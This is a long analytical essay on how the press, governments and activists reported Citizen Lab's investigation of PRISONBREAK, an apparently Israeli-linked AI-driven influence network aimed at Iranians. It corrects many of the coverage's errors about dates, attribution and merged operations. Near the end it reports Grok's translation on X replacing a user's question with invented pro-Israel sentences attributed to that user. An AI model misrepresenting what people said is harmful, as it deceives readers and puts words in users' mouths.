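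The National Iranian American Council (NIAC), a US advocacy group that favours diplomacy with Iran, had a stake in the story because its supporters have long complained of organised online abuse. NIAC's *Engineered Fear* presents the two investigations as confirmation of those complaints and writes of "thousands of fake accounts" that Israel "funded and managed", but neither investigation found thousands of accounts. The network that Fittarelli and colleagues describe posted in Persian and urged people inside Iran to revolt, and they did not study attacks on Iranian Americans. A report by a firm called Social Forensics, which NIAC also cites, covers that harassment and would be the place to look for evidence of it.

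### CyberScoop and Ynet

Two outlets worked from Citizen Lab's findings and left Pahlavi out. They avoided the merger but made other mistakes.

The American cybersecurity site CyberScoop published one of the fullest accounts in English, Derek B. Johnson's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran*. The headline is suitably cautious, but the first sentence calls the network "Israeli-backed" and attributes this to the researchers. Further down, Johnson writes more accurately that they "believe" an Israeli agency or subcontractor is responsible, but he never mentions that they could not attribute the network conclusively.

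Johnson also dates the Twelve-Day War to June 2023 instead of June 2025, and the Evin strike to 24 June instead of 23 June. The events in the article could not have happened in June 2023, when some of the accounts did not exist yet and the rest were dormant. Iran Daily, an Iranian state newspaper, reprinted the article under Johnson's byline on 6 October, changing "Israeli government" in the headline to "Israeli cabinet".

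CyberScoop's most useful addition is the example of STOIC, a Tel Aviv firm that researchers believe worked for the Israeli government. In 2024 Meta and OpenAI both named STOIC as the source of much of a fake-account campaign aimed at Americans and Canadians. David Agranovich of Meta told CyberScoop that year that such commercial firms hide who hired them. This precedent makes it more plausible that a contractor ran PRISONBREAK for the Israeli government, though nothing connects STOIC with the operation.

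*How an alleged Israeli AI influence campaign attempted to ignite revolution* appeared in Ynetnews, the English edition of Ynet, one of Israel's largest news sites. The article is more careful than most about Israel's role, noting that the report by Fittarelli and colleagues "stops short of definitively attributing the campaign to Israel". But several of its details go beyond the report. It says the fake strike video appeared "moments after" the bombing began, but the gap was 48 minutes. It refers to "Israeli working hours", though the working day in the report fits much of the Middle East. It also says the network was most active in late June, whereas the only peak the report names is in March.

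More seriously, Ynetnews in its last paragraph attributes statements to the researchers that appear in neither the PDF of 2 October nor the later web version. It quotes them as writing that the operation's scale was "relatively small for a nation known for its cyber and intelligence capabilities". It also reports them as saying that an Iranian opposition group might have run the operation, or even Iranian intelligence, as a trap to identify dissidents.

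A Hebrew source is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Citizen Lab's *Darren Linvill* page lists a Hebrew translation of the key findings, but the English original contains no such remark. The remark could have come from an interview, or an editor may have mistaken a Ynet journalist's own comment for a quotation. Its origin remains unknown, so it can't reliably be cited as Citizen Lab's view.

The report's argument from the timing of the Evin material counts against an opposition group acting alone. Its table excludes Iran as the operator because Iran was "the clear target" of the network. That is a poor reason to dismiss a trap for dissidents, which would have to look like an attack on the regime. A better objection is that Iranian intelligence would have had to improvise a deepfake of a surprise attack on its own country's prison during the bombing. The operation's small scale is also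 weak evidence against state involvement, because a powerful state can hire a contractor with a small team, and Fittarelli and colleagues note that many recently discovered influence operations attract little engagement.

### Few large news organisations covered it

No large international news organisation seems to have reported Citizen Lab's findings in English in October 2025. The BBC, the New York Times and ARD had published the fake Evin video in June and then withdrawn it, so they had a direct interest in who made it. The BBC also knew about the investigation, because it had answered Citizen Lab's questions about the fake BBC Persian items.

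Persian-language services reported more. NIAC lists reports by BBC Persian, the US-funded Radio Farda and Euronews Persian among its resources, though it doesn't say whether they covered PRISONBREAK, the Pahlavi campaign or both. Citizen Lab had published its key findings in Persian, which would have made it easier for these services to report them. Their Iranian readers may therefore have been more likely to hear about the story than the Western audiences who had seen the fake video on the news.

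There was little English coverage, and it was easy to miss. The AI Incident Database collects reports about each case it records, but its entry on PRISONBREAK, *Incident 1221*, lists only Citizen Lab's own report. The database's editors add material by hand and evidently missed the coverage in CyberScoop and Ynetnews. The attribution was uncertain and the network had reached few real users, either of which might have discouraged news editors from covering the operation.

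### Fittarelli's public comments

Fittarelli, who worked at Meta before joining Citizen Lab, gave Haaretz a comment that Dawn also printed. He said that autocracies commonly use such tools at home and abroad, but that "democratic governments should refrain from adopting the same methods". The printed comment doesn't include his reasons.

L'Orient Today reported that the fake accounts attached themselves to the real balcony protest, which helped the Iranian government present protest as the work of foreigners. According to Megiddo, the protest had genuine support regardless of the campaign. But once forged clips were circulating alongside real ones, the authorities could point to the forgeries to dismiss both.

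A defender of the operation could reply that Iran does the same to Israelis. Megiddo notes that Iranian campaigns have exploited anger inside Israel over Netanyahu and the cost of living. Iran's censorship of the press and the internet, which a defender could also cite, is a reason to hide how a message gets in, but it does not justify inventing witnesses or attributing made-up words to real singers who could go back to prison for them. Foreign broadcasters such as BBC Persian still address Iranians under their own names.

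Dawn left out the rest of Fittarelli's comment to Haaretz, in which he said that attributing an operation takes technical evidence that is rarely public and that the platforms usually control. On Bluesky, he called Israeli responsibility the explanation most consistent with the evidence and said the US government "could be responsible", though this was less likely.

In November, on *The Iran Podcast*, he described the operators as "trying to fake grassroots support for a campaign that was completely artificial". Citizen Lab announced that episode under the heading "Prison Break – Israeli Disinfo Operations". Like some journalists, it presented Israeli involvement as fact, though its report had called it most likely.

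### Errors that recur

The wording on responsibility varied widely:

| Source | How it described Israel's role |
|---|---|
| Schneier | "probably conducted by Israel" |
| Dawn | "very likely operated by the Israeli government or a contractor" |
| Ynetnews | "believed to be linked to Israel" |
| CyberScoop | "likely" in the headline, "Israeli-backed" in the opening |
| L'Orient Today | "fake Israeli accounts" |
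| OECD | "Israeli-backed networks" |
| NIAC | "funded and managed by Israel" |

The first three fairly summarise the report's main judgement. But none of the seven mentions the American hypothesis, which Citizen Lab rated "medium-high", and neither does Megiddo, possibly because it is not in the key findings. Fittarelli's thread mentioned it in one sentence near the end.

Writers also copied details from one another without checking them against the report. Haaretz, Dawn, L'Orient Today and the OECD summary all mention AI-generated profile photos, but they are probably repeating a single claim rather than confirming it independently.

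Merging the two operations is the most damaging error because it makes the case that Israel was responsible for PRISONBREAK look stronger. In October 2025 the Pahlavi campaign had insiders who described its staff and funding. PRISONBREAK had no such witnesses, and the case against Israel depended mainly on the timing of the network's posts. An article that merges the two treats the insiders' testimony as evidence about a network they may never have worked on. A claim that Israel "funded" PRISONBREAK, or that the network aimed to put Pahlavi on the throne, almost certainly comes from the Haaretz investigation and not from Citizen Lab.

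## Responses from Israel, Iran and the Iranian opposition

No Israeli official seems to have publicly confirmed or denied that Israel ran PRISONBREAK. Iranian state media readily used Citizen Lab's findings. That same week, Iran's foreign minister accused Israel of paying people to lie. His accusation concerned a separate matter, although it looks like a reply to the report. Iranians abroad argued mostly about Reza Pahlavi, and therefore about the campaign Haaretz had exposed rather than the network Citizen Lab had found.

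### Israel

The press office of the Israeli embassy in Washington "did not immediately respond" to CyberScoop's request for comment. There seems to be no official Israeli reaction to the findings, whether from the government, the military or Gila Gamliel, the minister whose posts the Pahlavi campaign reportedly tried to boost.

CyberScoop's report that the Israeli embassy "did not immediately respond" means only that no answer had arrived by the time of publication. Israel has apparently neither declined to comment nor issued a denial. Declining would show that a spokesperson had seen the question and chosen not to answer it, while a denial would commit the government to a claim that later evidence could contradict. The embassy's silence is therefore not a refusal to comment or an admission. Governments rarely discuss covert operations, their own or others', so silence would be expected under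 any of Citizen Lab's three hypotheses.

Israel sometimes answers such accusations. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had allocated $2 million to a campaign of fake accounts posing as Americans, and had hired the firm STOIC, which Meta and OpenAI also named, to run it. The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, reported that the ministry denied running any such campaign. That denial did not settle the matter, and a denial over PRISONBREAK might not have told readers much either, but it would have given them a claim to check.

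Ynetnews quotes no government response to Citizen Lab either. It cites Israeli officials only on the bombing of Evin, and reports that they suggested the aim was to encourage political prisoners to escape and to stir unrest among their supporters. If they did, that matters more than a comment on the report would have, because the fake accounts were telling people in Tehran that same day to go and free the inmates. A shared aim would strengthen the case for Israeli involvement. But Ynetnews neither names nor quotes an official for this part, and the same article credits the Citizen Lab researchers with statements that are not in their report, so the claim should be checked before anyone relies on it.

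Gamliel has campaigned openly for her position. Under her own name, she posted an AI-made video of a liberated Tehran titled "Next Year in a Free Tehran". According to Israel National News, it ends with the Israeli flag beside the flag of imperial Iran. It is unclear whether she knew about the fake accounts that helped to spread the video.

Israel's Diaspora Ministry accused Iran of similar conduct in June 2026. According to Israel National News, the ministry published a report on dozens of fake accounts that it said Iran was running, some posing as Israelis and others as international news outlets. PRISONBREAK's operators had used the same two methods on Iranians, with invented citizens and fake BBC bulletins. The closest thing to an Israeli acknowledgement of such methods was a Mossad officer's interview about the agency's influence work, which News Times (2026) summarised in May 2026.

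### How Iran Daily edited the story

The state newspaper Iran Daily reprinted CyberScoop's article across most of a page on 6 October 2025. The banner, *Exposing Israeli Ploys to Create Unrest in Iran* (2025), presents Israel's responsibility as fact, although the headline below it keeps CyberScoop's "likely". The newspaper chose as its pull quote the researchers' argument that the operators had known about the Evin strike in advance.

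Most of Johnson's text survived, including the wrong dates for the war and the strike. Someone at the newspaper did make a number of small changes:

| CyberScoop | Iran Daily |
|---|---|
| "Israeli government" | "Israeli cabinet" |
| "the country", meaning Israel | "the entity" |
| "Israeli hostages" held by Hamas | "Israeli captives" |
| Evin holds political prisoners "and dissidents of the Iranian regime" | Evin holds political prisoners |
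| Human Rights Watch has tracked mistreatment, torture and executions at Evin | Cut |
| The second Evin video combined AI imagery with real footage of repression | The video contained AI imagery |
| Two Israeli firms sell disinformation to "government clients" | They sell it to "cabinet clients" |

The first two changes presumably reflect Iran's refusal to recognise Israel as a state. The last one looks like an accident. Johnson meant governments in general, but because the page uses "cabinet" for "Israeli government" throughout, readers will think that the two firms work for the Israeli government.

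The cuts about Evin are more serious. Iran Daily's readers learned only that the second video used AI imagery, so they could easily have concluded that the abuse it showed was also fabricated. The article also dropped the sentence about torture, so it no longer explained why a call to free Evin's prisoners might appeal to Iranians.

No Iranian official seems to have commented on PRISONBREAK itself. NIAC lists an item from Nour News among the Persian-language coverage of the two investigations. Nour News is close to Iran's Supreme National Security Council, so its coverage suggests that people near the top of the state knew about the investigations. They may have seen little to gain from drawing attention to a network that had reached few Iranians and mainly urged them to overthrow the government.

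Iranian state media returned to the subject of fake accounts a year later. On 7 November 2026, Press TV's *Fake X accounts posing as Iranians campaigned for Netanyahu during Israeli elections* (2026) described hundreds of accounts that had backed the prime minister in the previous month's election. The finding came from Haaretz, and the accounts had urged Israelis to support Netanyahu on election day, according to Radio Farda. Three days later, Press TV's *Fake accounts promoting Pahlavi, Netanyahu part of ‘coordinated political manipulation’* (2026) quoted a researcher named Toossi, who argued that such operations had gone on for years, particularly since 2022. Because the election accounts addressed Israeli voters and PRISONBREAK addressed Iranians in Persian, the story is not new evidence about PRISONBREAK.

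### Araghchi's post about paid lies

On 6 October 2025, four days after Citizen Lab published its report, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote on X, "We don't pay people to lie on social media. That's what Israel does." The timing makes the post look like Iran's response to PRISONBREAK.

It was in fact a response to a story about paid influencers. Iran Daily's *Araghchi raps Israel’s social media push to sway US public opinion* ties the post to a report by the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for a more restrained American foreign policy. The institute had found documents, filed under the US law on foreign agents, about an "Influencer Campaign" that Israel's foreign ministry was funding through a contractor called Bridges Partners. Between 14 and 18 influencers were reportedly receiving around $7,000 for each post that improved Israel's image among Americans.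 (NIAC's *Engineered Fear* changes this to $7,000 a day.)

Iran International's *Iran’s top diplomat wades into online row over murky Mideast influence ops* (2025) reports that the CNN commentator Van Jones had said on television that Iranian and Qatari disinformation was fuelling public outrage over images of dead children in Gaza. Jones apologised after heavy criticism, and Araghchi cited the apology in his post. Jones had accused Iran of manipulating Americans, and the influencer story let Araghchi make the same accusation against Israel.

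The influencers were real people, and the contract behind their posts was in a public filing, though their followers may not have known about it, whereas PRISONBREAK's accounts used invented identities. Quoting Araghchi's post as Iran's reaction to Citizen Lab therefore attributes to Iran a position on PRISONBREAK that it never took, and makes the operation sound like paid advertising.

### What Araghchi's critics answered

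The first half of Araghchi's post drew more criticism than the second. Critics pointed out that Iran shuts down the internet during protests, censors independent media and runs cyber units that spread state messaging and harass dissidents. "Iran's first target is its own citizens," Siamak Aram, who leads the National Solidarity Group for Iran, told Iran International, a London-based broadcaster strongly critical of the Islamic Republic. The broadcaster cited the rapper Toomaj Salehi, whom Iran imprisoned and reportedly tortured. Two months earlier, PRISONBREAK's operators had put Salehi's face into their fake "Baraye" video without his consent.

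Laurence Norman of the Wall Street Journal replied to Araghchi with a sarcastic "No never" and a link to a New York Post article. The article described a study of Iranian bots that had tried to stop the United States from bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Israel Hayom (2025), which had covered the study in July, reported a total of 241,712 posts. The accounts posted around the clock, sent thousands of messages a day and repeated one another almost word for word. This is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of who was in charge, and Citizen Lab faced the same gap with PRISONBREAK's office hours. The Israeli government, which had an obvious interest in the result, had commissioned the study.

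Iran International also cited research by the Israel Internet Association, which analysed 592 fact-checks of false claims about the Twelve-Day War. The fact-checks came from 50 organisations in 23 countries. In 72% of cases the falsehood mainly served Iran, and in 24% it could have served Israel. The Jerusalem Post reported that 90% of the AI-generated content mainly served Iran.

The association's figures are decent evidence that pro-Iranian fakes dominated the visible part of the information war, but they can't be used to compare the size of the two governments' covert operations. The association classified falsehoods by which side they helped, not by who made them, and a video of Tel Aviv in ruins may have been made by someone in any country who wanted clicks. Iran International acknowledged that it was unclear how much of the material Tehran had directed. The sample also contains only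 what fact-checkers chose to examine, and they had little reason to examine most of PRISONBREAK's output, which almost nobody saw.

Later evidence about Iran's own conduct is more direct. In January 2026, the open-source research group Golden Owl reported finding thousands of coordinated accounts on X and Instagram that supported the Iranian state, according to Iran International's *Iran-linked influence campaign targeted Western debate on uprising* (2026). The accounts stayed active while the government had cut off the internet for ordinary Iranians, and Golden Owl took this to mean that the operators either had privileged access or worked from abroad. Tuquero (2026), writing for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that Iran released AI-generated imagery through state-affiliated channels and used inauthentic accounts during the 2026 war.

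Araghchi's denial is therefore hard to believe. But Iran's record is irrelevant to whether Israel ran PRISONBREAK, and some critics applied the same standard to everyone. Marcus Kolga, who directs the Canadian monitoring group DisinfoWatch, told Iran International that registered influence campaigns are lawful if they follow disclosure rules, while operations with fake personas and hidden funding are malign "regardless of who is behind them". PRISONBREAK could not meet that standard, though the influencer contract might.

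### NIAC and the harassment of 2022

NIAC, the Iranian American advocacy group, published a second article in response to Jones. *When Van Jones Blamed “Iranian Propaganda”* describes "armies of fake personas" controlled by Israeli operatives and contractors. Like the "thousands of fake accounts" in NIAC's first article, this description goes well beyond what Citizen Lab or Haaretz found.

NIAC's larger numbers may come from an older dispute. During the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022, opponents attacked NIAC and other Iranian Americans who favoured diplomacy with Tehran, and some of the targets received threats of rape and murder. NIAC commissioned the firm Social Forensics, which examined 1.5 million tweets attacking 23 people and organisations. NIAC concludes that hundreds of thousands of fake accounts took part.

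*Manufacturing opposition*, published by Ahram Online, the English-language site of an Egyptian state newspaper, gives more of the firm's data. About 213,000 accounts wrote the 1.5 million tweets over three months, or only about seven each. Nearly half of the accounts had fewer than 100 followers. About 46% were created in 2021 or 2022, and 24% after Mahsa Amini's death in September 2022, which set off the protests.

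This pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't establish that all 213,000 accounts were fake. A mass protest movement gives real people a reason to open accounts, and new accounts have few followers. Iranians who fear arrest also have good reason to stay anonymous, so an account with a crown emoji in place of a name could just as easily belong to a real monarchist as to an operator. Some of the accounts were very probably fake, and the firm described the use of sock puppets, which are false identities that one person controls. But NIAC treats the total number of participants as the number of fake accounts.

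NIAC's evidence of a link to Israel is even weaker. Its most concrete evidence is that official Israeli accounts, including the state's Persian-language channel, followed dozens of the fake ones. But someone who runs a government's Persian channel would naturally follow accounts that praise Israel, and might not know or care whether they were real. NIAC also argues that only a state could have organised activity on this scale, but even if that is true, it doesn't show which state was responsible.

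The harassment is still real, and NIAC is more candid than Araghchi about Iran's conduct. It acknowledges that Iran engages in online propaganda and says that Iran has attacked NIAC too. But its article wrongly uses Citizen Lab's report as proof of what happened in 2022, before PRISONBREAK's accounts existed.

### The reply from Pahlavi's camp

In a 2026 opinion article for The Jerusalem Post, Pahlavi's communications director, a former head of news at the Persian-language channel Manoto TV, responded to a later Haaretz story. According to DW's summary, Haaretz and the New York Times had reported that Israeli officials explored installing Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's hardline former president, as a figurehead if the Islamic Republic fell. The communications director called the story a distortion that could destroy ordinary Iranians' trust in Israel, and cited the October 2025 investigation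 as an earlier example of Haaretz harming the opposition.

According to the article, Haaretz claimed that Pahlavi's massive online support was "merely an artificial network of Israeli-funded bots". Its rebuttal is that millions of Iranians went into the streets on 8 and 9 January 2026 after Pahlavi called on them to. This turnout supposedly proved that the movement was real and that Haaretz had dismissed living people as bots.

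Gur Megiddo reported in Haaretz in October that fake accounts had promoted Pahlavi, not that all of Pahlavi's support was fake. He wrote before the marches of the following January, so he could not have been dismissing the people who took part.

The protests also don't disprove what Megiddo's insiders had described. Even a large crowd in Tehran isn't evidence about whether someone in Israel was paying for fake accounts a year or two earlier, since a politician can have both millions of real followers and a few hundred fake ones.

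Some evidence of that mixture comes from the same month. With protests under way in Iranian cities, Al Jazeera's *Network linked to Israel pushes to shape external Iran protest narrative* reported that Israeli officials and suspicious accounts were pushing the hashtag #FreeThePersianPeople in a coordinated campaign. Al Jazeera, which belongs to the Qatari state, is not neutral about Israel. But its account claims only that people outside Iran were trying to shape how the world understood the protests, which could be true even if the protests were real.

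### Was Pahlavi's support manufactured?

Fake accounts promoting a politician do not prove that the politician has no real supporters, though Pahlavi's critics sometimes argue as if they do. An operator may prefer to boost someone who is already popular, because fake supporters are more convincing among real ones.

In *Our Man For Tehran*, Alex Shams argues that media manipulation built up Pahlavi's standing, but grants that growing numbers of Iranians seem to embrace him. Neither camp addresses the possibility that the fakery helped create real support. People who think everyone else already backs a leader may decide he is the one with a chance. If so, the January crowds could be genuine and still be partly a result of the manipulation. Nobody has measured this effect, and PRISONBREAK itself is an unlikely cause, because few real people saw its posts and they mainly called for revolt rather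 than restoring the monarchy.

The protests are only partial evidence of how much support Pahlavi has inside Iran. In early March 2026 The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, described him as a driving force behind the new protests who had a mixed reputation at home. Raz Zimmt, the Israeli specialist whom Haaretz consulted, had said before January that most Iranians want change but not a monarchy. If many people answered Pahlavi's call, Zimmt underestimated his ability to mobilise them, but that would not show that they want him as shah, since people who march against a government do not all agree on what should replace it. The figure of "millions" comes from the communications director, and the article gives no source for it.

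Another theory, from January 2026, blames Tehran for the fake support. The Spanish magazine Atalayar wrote that cyber units linked to the Revolutionary Guards had infiltrated monarchist networks. They supposedly posted from inside Iran with "white" SIM cards, which give approved users unfiltered internet access. The cyber-intelligence firm Treadstone 71 similarly claimed that 90% of online engagement with Pahlavi was inorganic, and that the Revolutionary Guards ran a network of 356,000 accounts to turn him into an opposition leader they could control.

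This would be one of the largest state operations ever exposed. Iran Today's *The Anatomy of a Mirage*, an anonymous critique named after the firm's report, points out that a discovery of that size would normally occupy the cybersecurity press for weeks. The theory is also hard to reconcile with Golden Owl's finding that pro-government accounts attacked Pahlavi's supporters. It is still possible, because a state can attack a movement from outside while its agents make trouble within it. But infiltrating a movement is much easier than inventing nine-tenths of it, and only infiltration is at all plausible on this evidence.

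Israel and Iran could each have run some of the accounts that praised Pahlavi, for opposite reasons. A percentage for "fake support" would therefore be little help in identifying who was responsible, and even a reliable one would measure activity on X, not opinion in Iran.

### Did the reporting endanger dissidents?

The most serious charge in the Jerusalem Post article is that Haaretz put people in danger. Pahlavi's communications director writes that Iranian state television broadcast the investigation, and that the authorities used it as a pretext to arrest activists, torture them and force them to confess to spying.

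The fear is credible. Iran Daily had used Citizen Lab's findings in a similar way, under a banner about Israeli "ploys to create unrest". An interrogator who wants to call a protester an Israeli agent would find the Haaretz article useful. But the communications director names no detainee, broadcast or court case in which the article played a part, so it is unclear whether it led to any arrests that would not have happened anyway.

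Even if it did, the people who ran the fake accounts would share the blame, and the Jerusalem Post article does not mention them. Silence from journalists would also have been risky, because the real women in a Telegram group run by one of PRISONBREAK's invented women had no other way of learning that she was not real.

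## April 2026: IBTimes UK and Caitlin Johnstone

On 21 April 2026 an X user named Abier Khatib posted a clip from a video by the Israeli company Generative AI for Good. Khatib wrote that the company "creates AI-generated portrayals of Iranian 'victims' to stir support for regime change". Within three days IBTimes UK had published an article with almost the same accusation in its headline, but the text was about PRISONBREAK and the Pahlavi campaign. No known evidence connects the company with either operation.

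### What Generative AI for Good makes

Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech founded Generative AI for Good, a consultancy in Tel Aviv. In its project Hearing Their Voices, survivors of sexual violence in war describe what happened to them, and the company gives each speaker an AI-generated face to hide her identity. The short films combine the testimony with footage from conflict zones, according to The JC (2025). "We keep it as close to the real deal as possible," Mlamdovsky Somech told the newspaper.

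The company launched the project in Geneva on 9 December 2025, with the Kigali Genocide Memorial and the United Nations Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR) as co-organisers. *AI for Peace* (2025), UNITAR's concept note for the event, describes the films as a safe way to share survivors' accounts. The women featured at the launch included a Druze, a Yazidi and a Ukrainian. The project therefore began nearly three months before the 2026 war and was not originally about Iran.

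The Iranian testimony came out on 9 March 2026, nine days into the war, ahead of a UN side event in New York. The speaker, under the pseudonym Maral, says security forces arrested her during the crackdown on the January protests. According to Kayhan Life's *I Am Not Afraid*, men raped her and other detained women in groups for a week. She says the men spoke Arabic and included Afghans as well as Iranians. After her release she attempted suicide twice.

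Nobody outside the project seems to have checked this account. Kayhan Life, an Iranian exile publication, mentions no doctor, fellow prisoner or human rights investigator who confirmed any part of it. The page for an award that the project won, SIMA Studios' *Hearing Their Voices* (2026), says that the company collected all the testimonies "ethically and with informed consent". But consent to publish a story doesn't mean that anyone verified it, and the assurance probably came from the company itself. UNITAR's involvement doesn't corroborate the account either, because the Geneva launch took place a month before the events Maral describes.

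The company's partners also disagree about whose voice the audience hears. Kayhan Life reports that the video preserves Maral's "real voice". The firm that supplied the voice technology free of charge instead describes "anonymized AI-generated voices" that remove the risk of recognition (Leibowitz, *ElevenLabs partnership with Generative AI for Good launched at United Nations*). The JC also mentions synthetic voices that translate testimony into English.

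There may be an innocent explanation, as Maral could be speaking Persian in her own voice while the other films use translated voices. But then the men who detained her might recognise her, which is the danger the project is supposed to remove. If her voice is synthetic, calling it real is misleading. The company could easily clarify whether the voice is hers.

### What the critics alleged

The Canary, a left-wing British website, attacked the company on 22 April, writing that its idea of a "positive" use of deepfakes appeared to be helping the war on Iran. The article also pointed to the staff: a creative director who promotes accounts of mass rape during the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, a marketing manager who served in a "Psychotechnical Headquarter" of the Israeli military, and a founder who called AI "a secret weapon of ours" in early 2024. The Australian writer Caitlin Johnstone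 repeated the article's main points on 28 April in *Three Recent Examples of AI Being Used for Empire Propaganda* (2026).

Some of these points are weaker than others. Johnstone calls the accounts of mass rape "discredited", but the UN's envoy on sexual violence in conflict, Pramila Patten, reported in March 2024 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that rape and gang rape took place during the attack. Some individual stories were false. "Psychotechnical" sounds like psychological warfare, but the word normally refers to aptitude testing. Most Jewish Israelis also do military service of some kind.

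The founder's statements are better evidence. In an interview at a 2025 conference, reported in CTech's *Generative AI for Good*, Mlamdovsky Somech said the company used "this dangerous and risky technology in a proactive way for doing good". CTech lists the "Jewish and Israeli narrative" among the company's causes, along with domestic violence and antisemitism. *Exposed*, by the Palestinian outlet Quds News Network, quotes a Hebrew opinion article in which Mlamdovsky Somech wrote that Israel could become a leader in technology that would help "shape positive narratives" and keep the country safe.

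Quds News Network also reports that the company has worked with Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs. If so, the company has a real tie to the government. The same ministry reportedly paid STOIC for a campaign of fake American accounts, though the ministry denied running it.

There are good reasons to regard the company as partisan, but they don't show that its witnesses are imaginary. Quds News Network says near the top of its article that the women are "entirely imagined". Its only evidence is that outsiders cannot check the testimonies, which would also be true if the women were real and their identities were disguised.

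The company does not seem to have answered these accusations publicly. Its explanations of its method all predate 21 April, and they cover why it hides survivors' faces but not how it verifies their stories.

### Eight real prisoners

A separate argument about Iranian women and AI began the same day. On the morning of 21 April, Donald Trump posted a collage of eight women's faces and asked Iran's leaders to release them. His post included a screenshot from Eyal Yakoby, an American pro-Israel activist, who claimed Iran was about to hang all eight. Iran's judiciary called the story "fake news".

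Three days later, Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS showed in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (2026) that both versions were wrong. All eight names belong to women who had been arrested or had disappeared since the January protests. The photographs were real too, but someone had apparently used AI to smooth the faces and add matching black backgrounds. Iran was not about to hang the eight women, though one of them, Bita Hemmati, had a confirmed death sentence, which a Tehran court had passed earlier that month, and another faced a charge that can carry the death penalty.

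The retouched photographs made it easier for the Iranian government to mock the whole subject. After Trump claimed to have saved the women, Iran's embassy in South Africa posted eight entirely AI-generated portraits of women in hijab. In the caption, the embassy wrote that Iran would execute these girls tomorrow as well, and thanked ChatGPT.

Quds News Network opened its article on Generative AI for Good with the collage, but conceded that the company may have had no connection to it. It also repeated the judiciary's statement that none of the eight faced execution, without mentioning Hemmati's sentence.

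### The IBTimes UK article

In a headline beginning "Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims", IBTimes UK accused the project of manufacturing support for regime change. The wording closely resembles Khatib's post, which also has an "Israeli-linked project", Iranian "victims" and "support for regime change". The headline writer probably drew on the post, since the article embeds it. But Khatib wrote of AI-generated "portrayals", which the headline writer changed to "fake" victims, a more definite claim.

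The article names the company only in the embedded post and never discusses it. It also doesn't describe anyone inventing the kind of victims mentioned in the headline. The closest example is PRISONBREAK's fake music video, which uses the faces of three real singers who had been in prison. Someone who read the headline and then the text would naturally have concluded that Citizen Lab had investigated Generative AI for Good and found that Israel was behind it.

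IBTimes UK embedded a second post, in which the American commentator Owen Shroyer asks why "they all have the exact same head shot". The post is also from 21 April and is almost certainly about Trump's collage, but it appears without explanation in a passage about PRISONBREAK. Under that headline, it further encourages readers to mistake real prisoners for computer-generated ones.

The article summarises much of Citizen Lab's report correctly and treats the Pahlavi campaign as a separate operation. It also contains these errors:

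| IBTimes UK | The original findings |
|---|---|
| The fake strike video appeared at 11:52, and a second account shared it at 12:05 | The 11:52 post only announced an explosion; the video first appeared on X, as far as the researchers could tell, at 12:05 |
| The fake strike video drew more than 46,000 views | The second Evin video, which called on people to free the prisoners, drew them |
| The accounts "activated in synchrony" with the war of June 2025 | They became active in January 2025, and their later activity followed the war "at least in part" |
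| They posted during "Israeli working hours" | The hours fit a working day in much of the Middle East |
| An invented woman who invited Iranian women to a Telegram group appears as part of the Pahlavi campaign | Haaretz connected that account with PRISONBREAK |
| The operation is "one of the first confirmed examples" of a state doing this | Citizen Lab could not conclusively attribute it |

The first error affects the argument about who was responsible. Fittarelli and colleagues inferred advance knowledge from how quickly the fake appeared after the first bombs. The actual interval was 48 minutes, which IBTimes UK understates by 13 minutes. The longer interval makes it more plausible that a skilled team improvised.

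Relying on the view count leads to a mistake about what succeeded. The strike video mattered because newsrooms published it, and through them it presumably reached far more than 46,000 people. There is no sign that the second video persuaded anyone to march on the prison.

The article contradicts itself about who ran the operation. Its first sentence accurately describes the network as "most likely operated by an Israeli government entity or contractor", but its last paragraph calls the operation a "confirmed" example of a state actor at work. Nothing in between supports the change. IBTimes UK also leaves out the possibility of American responsibility, as did the outlets that covered the report in October 2025.

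The mismatched headline misled at least one reader. On 24 April a user of the British forum Mumsnet started a thread, *AI firm in Israel uses deepfake rape survivor videos* (2026), and gave three links as sources on the company. They led to The Canary, an Al Jazeera video about "fake AI victims", and a copy of the IBTimes UK article on the news portal MSN. The article contains no reporting on any AI firm or rape survivor.

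### Johnstone's three examples

Johnstone published her article on 28 April. Consortium News, an American site critical of US foreign policy, republished it the next day as *Imperial Propaganda Brought to You by AI*. The article does not discuss PRISONBREAK, but it is relevant because it covered the same subject in the same week as the IBTimes UK article. A reader who had just seen the IBTimes UK headline could easily assume that both articles described the same operation.

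Johnstone presents three recent cases in which she believes generative AI was used to promote propaganda for American and Israeli war aims. The first is Generative AI for Good.

The second concerns Canva, a graphic design platform. A user found that its Magic Layers feature, which separates a flat image into editable parts, had changed "cats for Palestine" to "cats for Ukraine". The Verge, which she quotes, reported that the feature did not change related words such as "Gaza", and that Canva said it had fixed the problem.

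The third is a translation on X by Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company. A user had asked in Spanish, "What is your opinion about Israel?" Grok replaced the question with several English sentences that called Israel "a resilient nation with a rich history and vibrant culture" and appealed for empathy on all sides. Other users attached a Community Note warning that the original poster had written none of this, and the translation was later removed.

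Johnstone concedes that none of these cases did much damage, and calls them "ham-fisted". But she expects the manipulation to become harder to notice as the technology improves and more information passes through it. She also argues that the people who own the technology will not resist, because American tech founders become billionaires only if they "collaborate with the imperial machine".

Johnstone draws on a 2017 warning from Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, to describe where she thinks this will end. Assange said AI would plan campaigns to influence people the way a chess program plans moves, "twenty to thirty moves ahead". Johnstone writes that people in such a world would see only "empire-approved information" and never know it.

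### What the examples show about intent

This argument works only if the examples show people using AI to advance a political aim, not just AI systems producing results that happen to suit one.

Generative AI for Good meets that test, because its founder has said openly that the technology should serve Israel's image, among other causes. Deception remains unproven. Persuading people with true testimony is also advocacy, and human rights organisations do it routinely.

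The Canva case is weak evidence of intent. Someone who wanted to suppress support for Palestinians would hardly have left "Gaza" untouched or inserted another country's name, which every user would notice. An image model that has seen many slogans ending in "for Ukraine" might make this substitution by itself, though that is only a guess. Canva reportedly said it had fixed the fault, but that doesn't explain the cause. Johnstone offers no evidence that the change was deliberate, and it's difficult to see how inserting "Ukraine" would promote a war on Iran.

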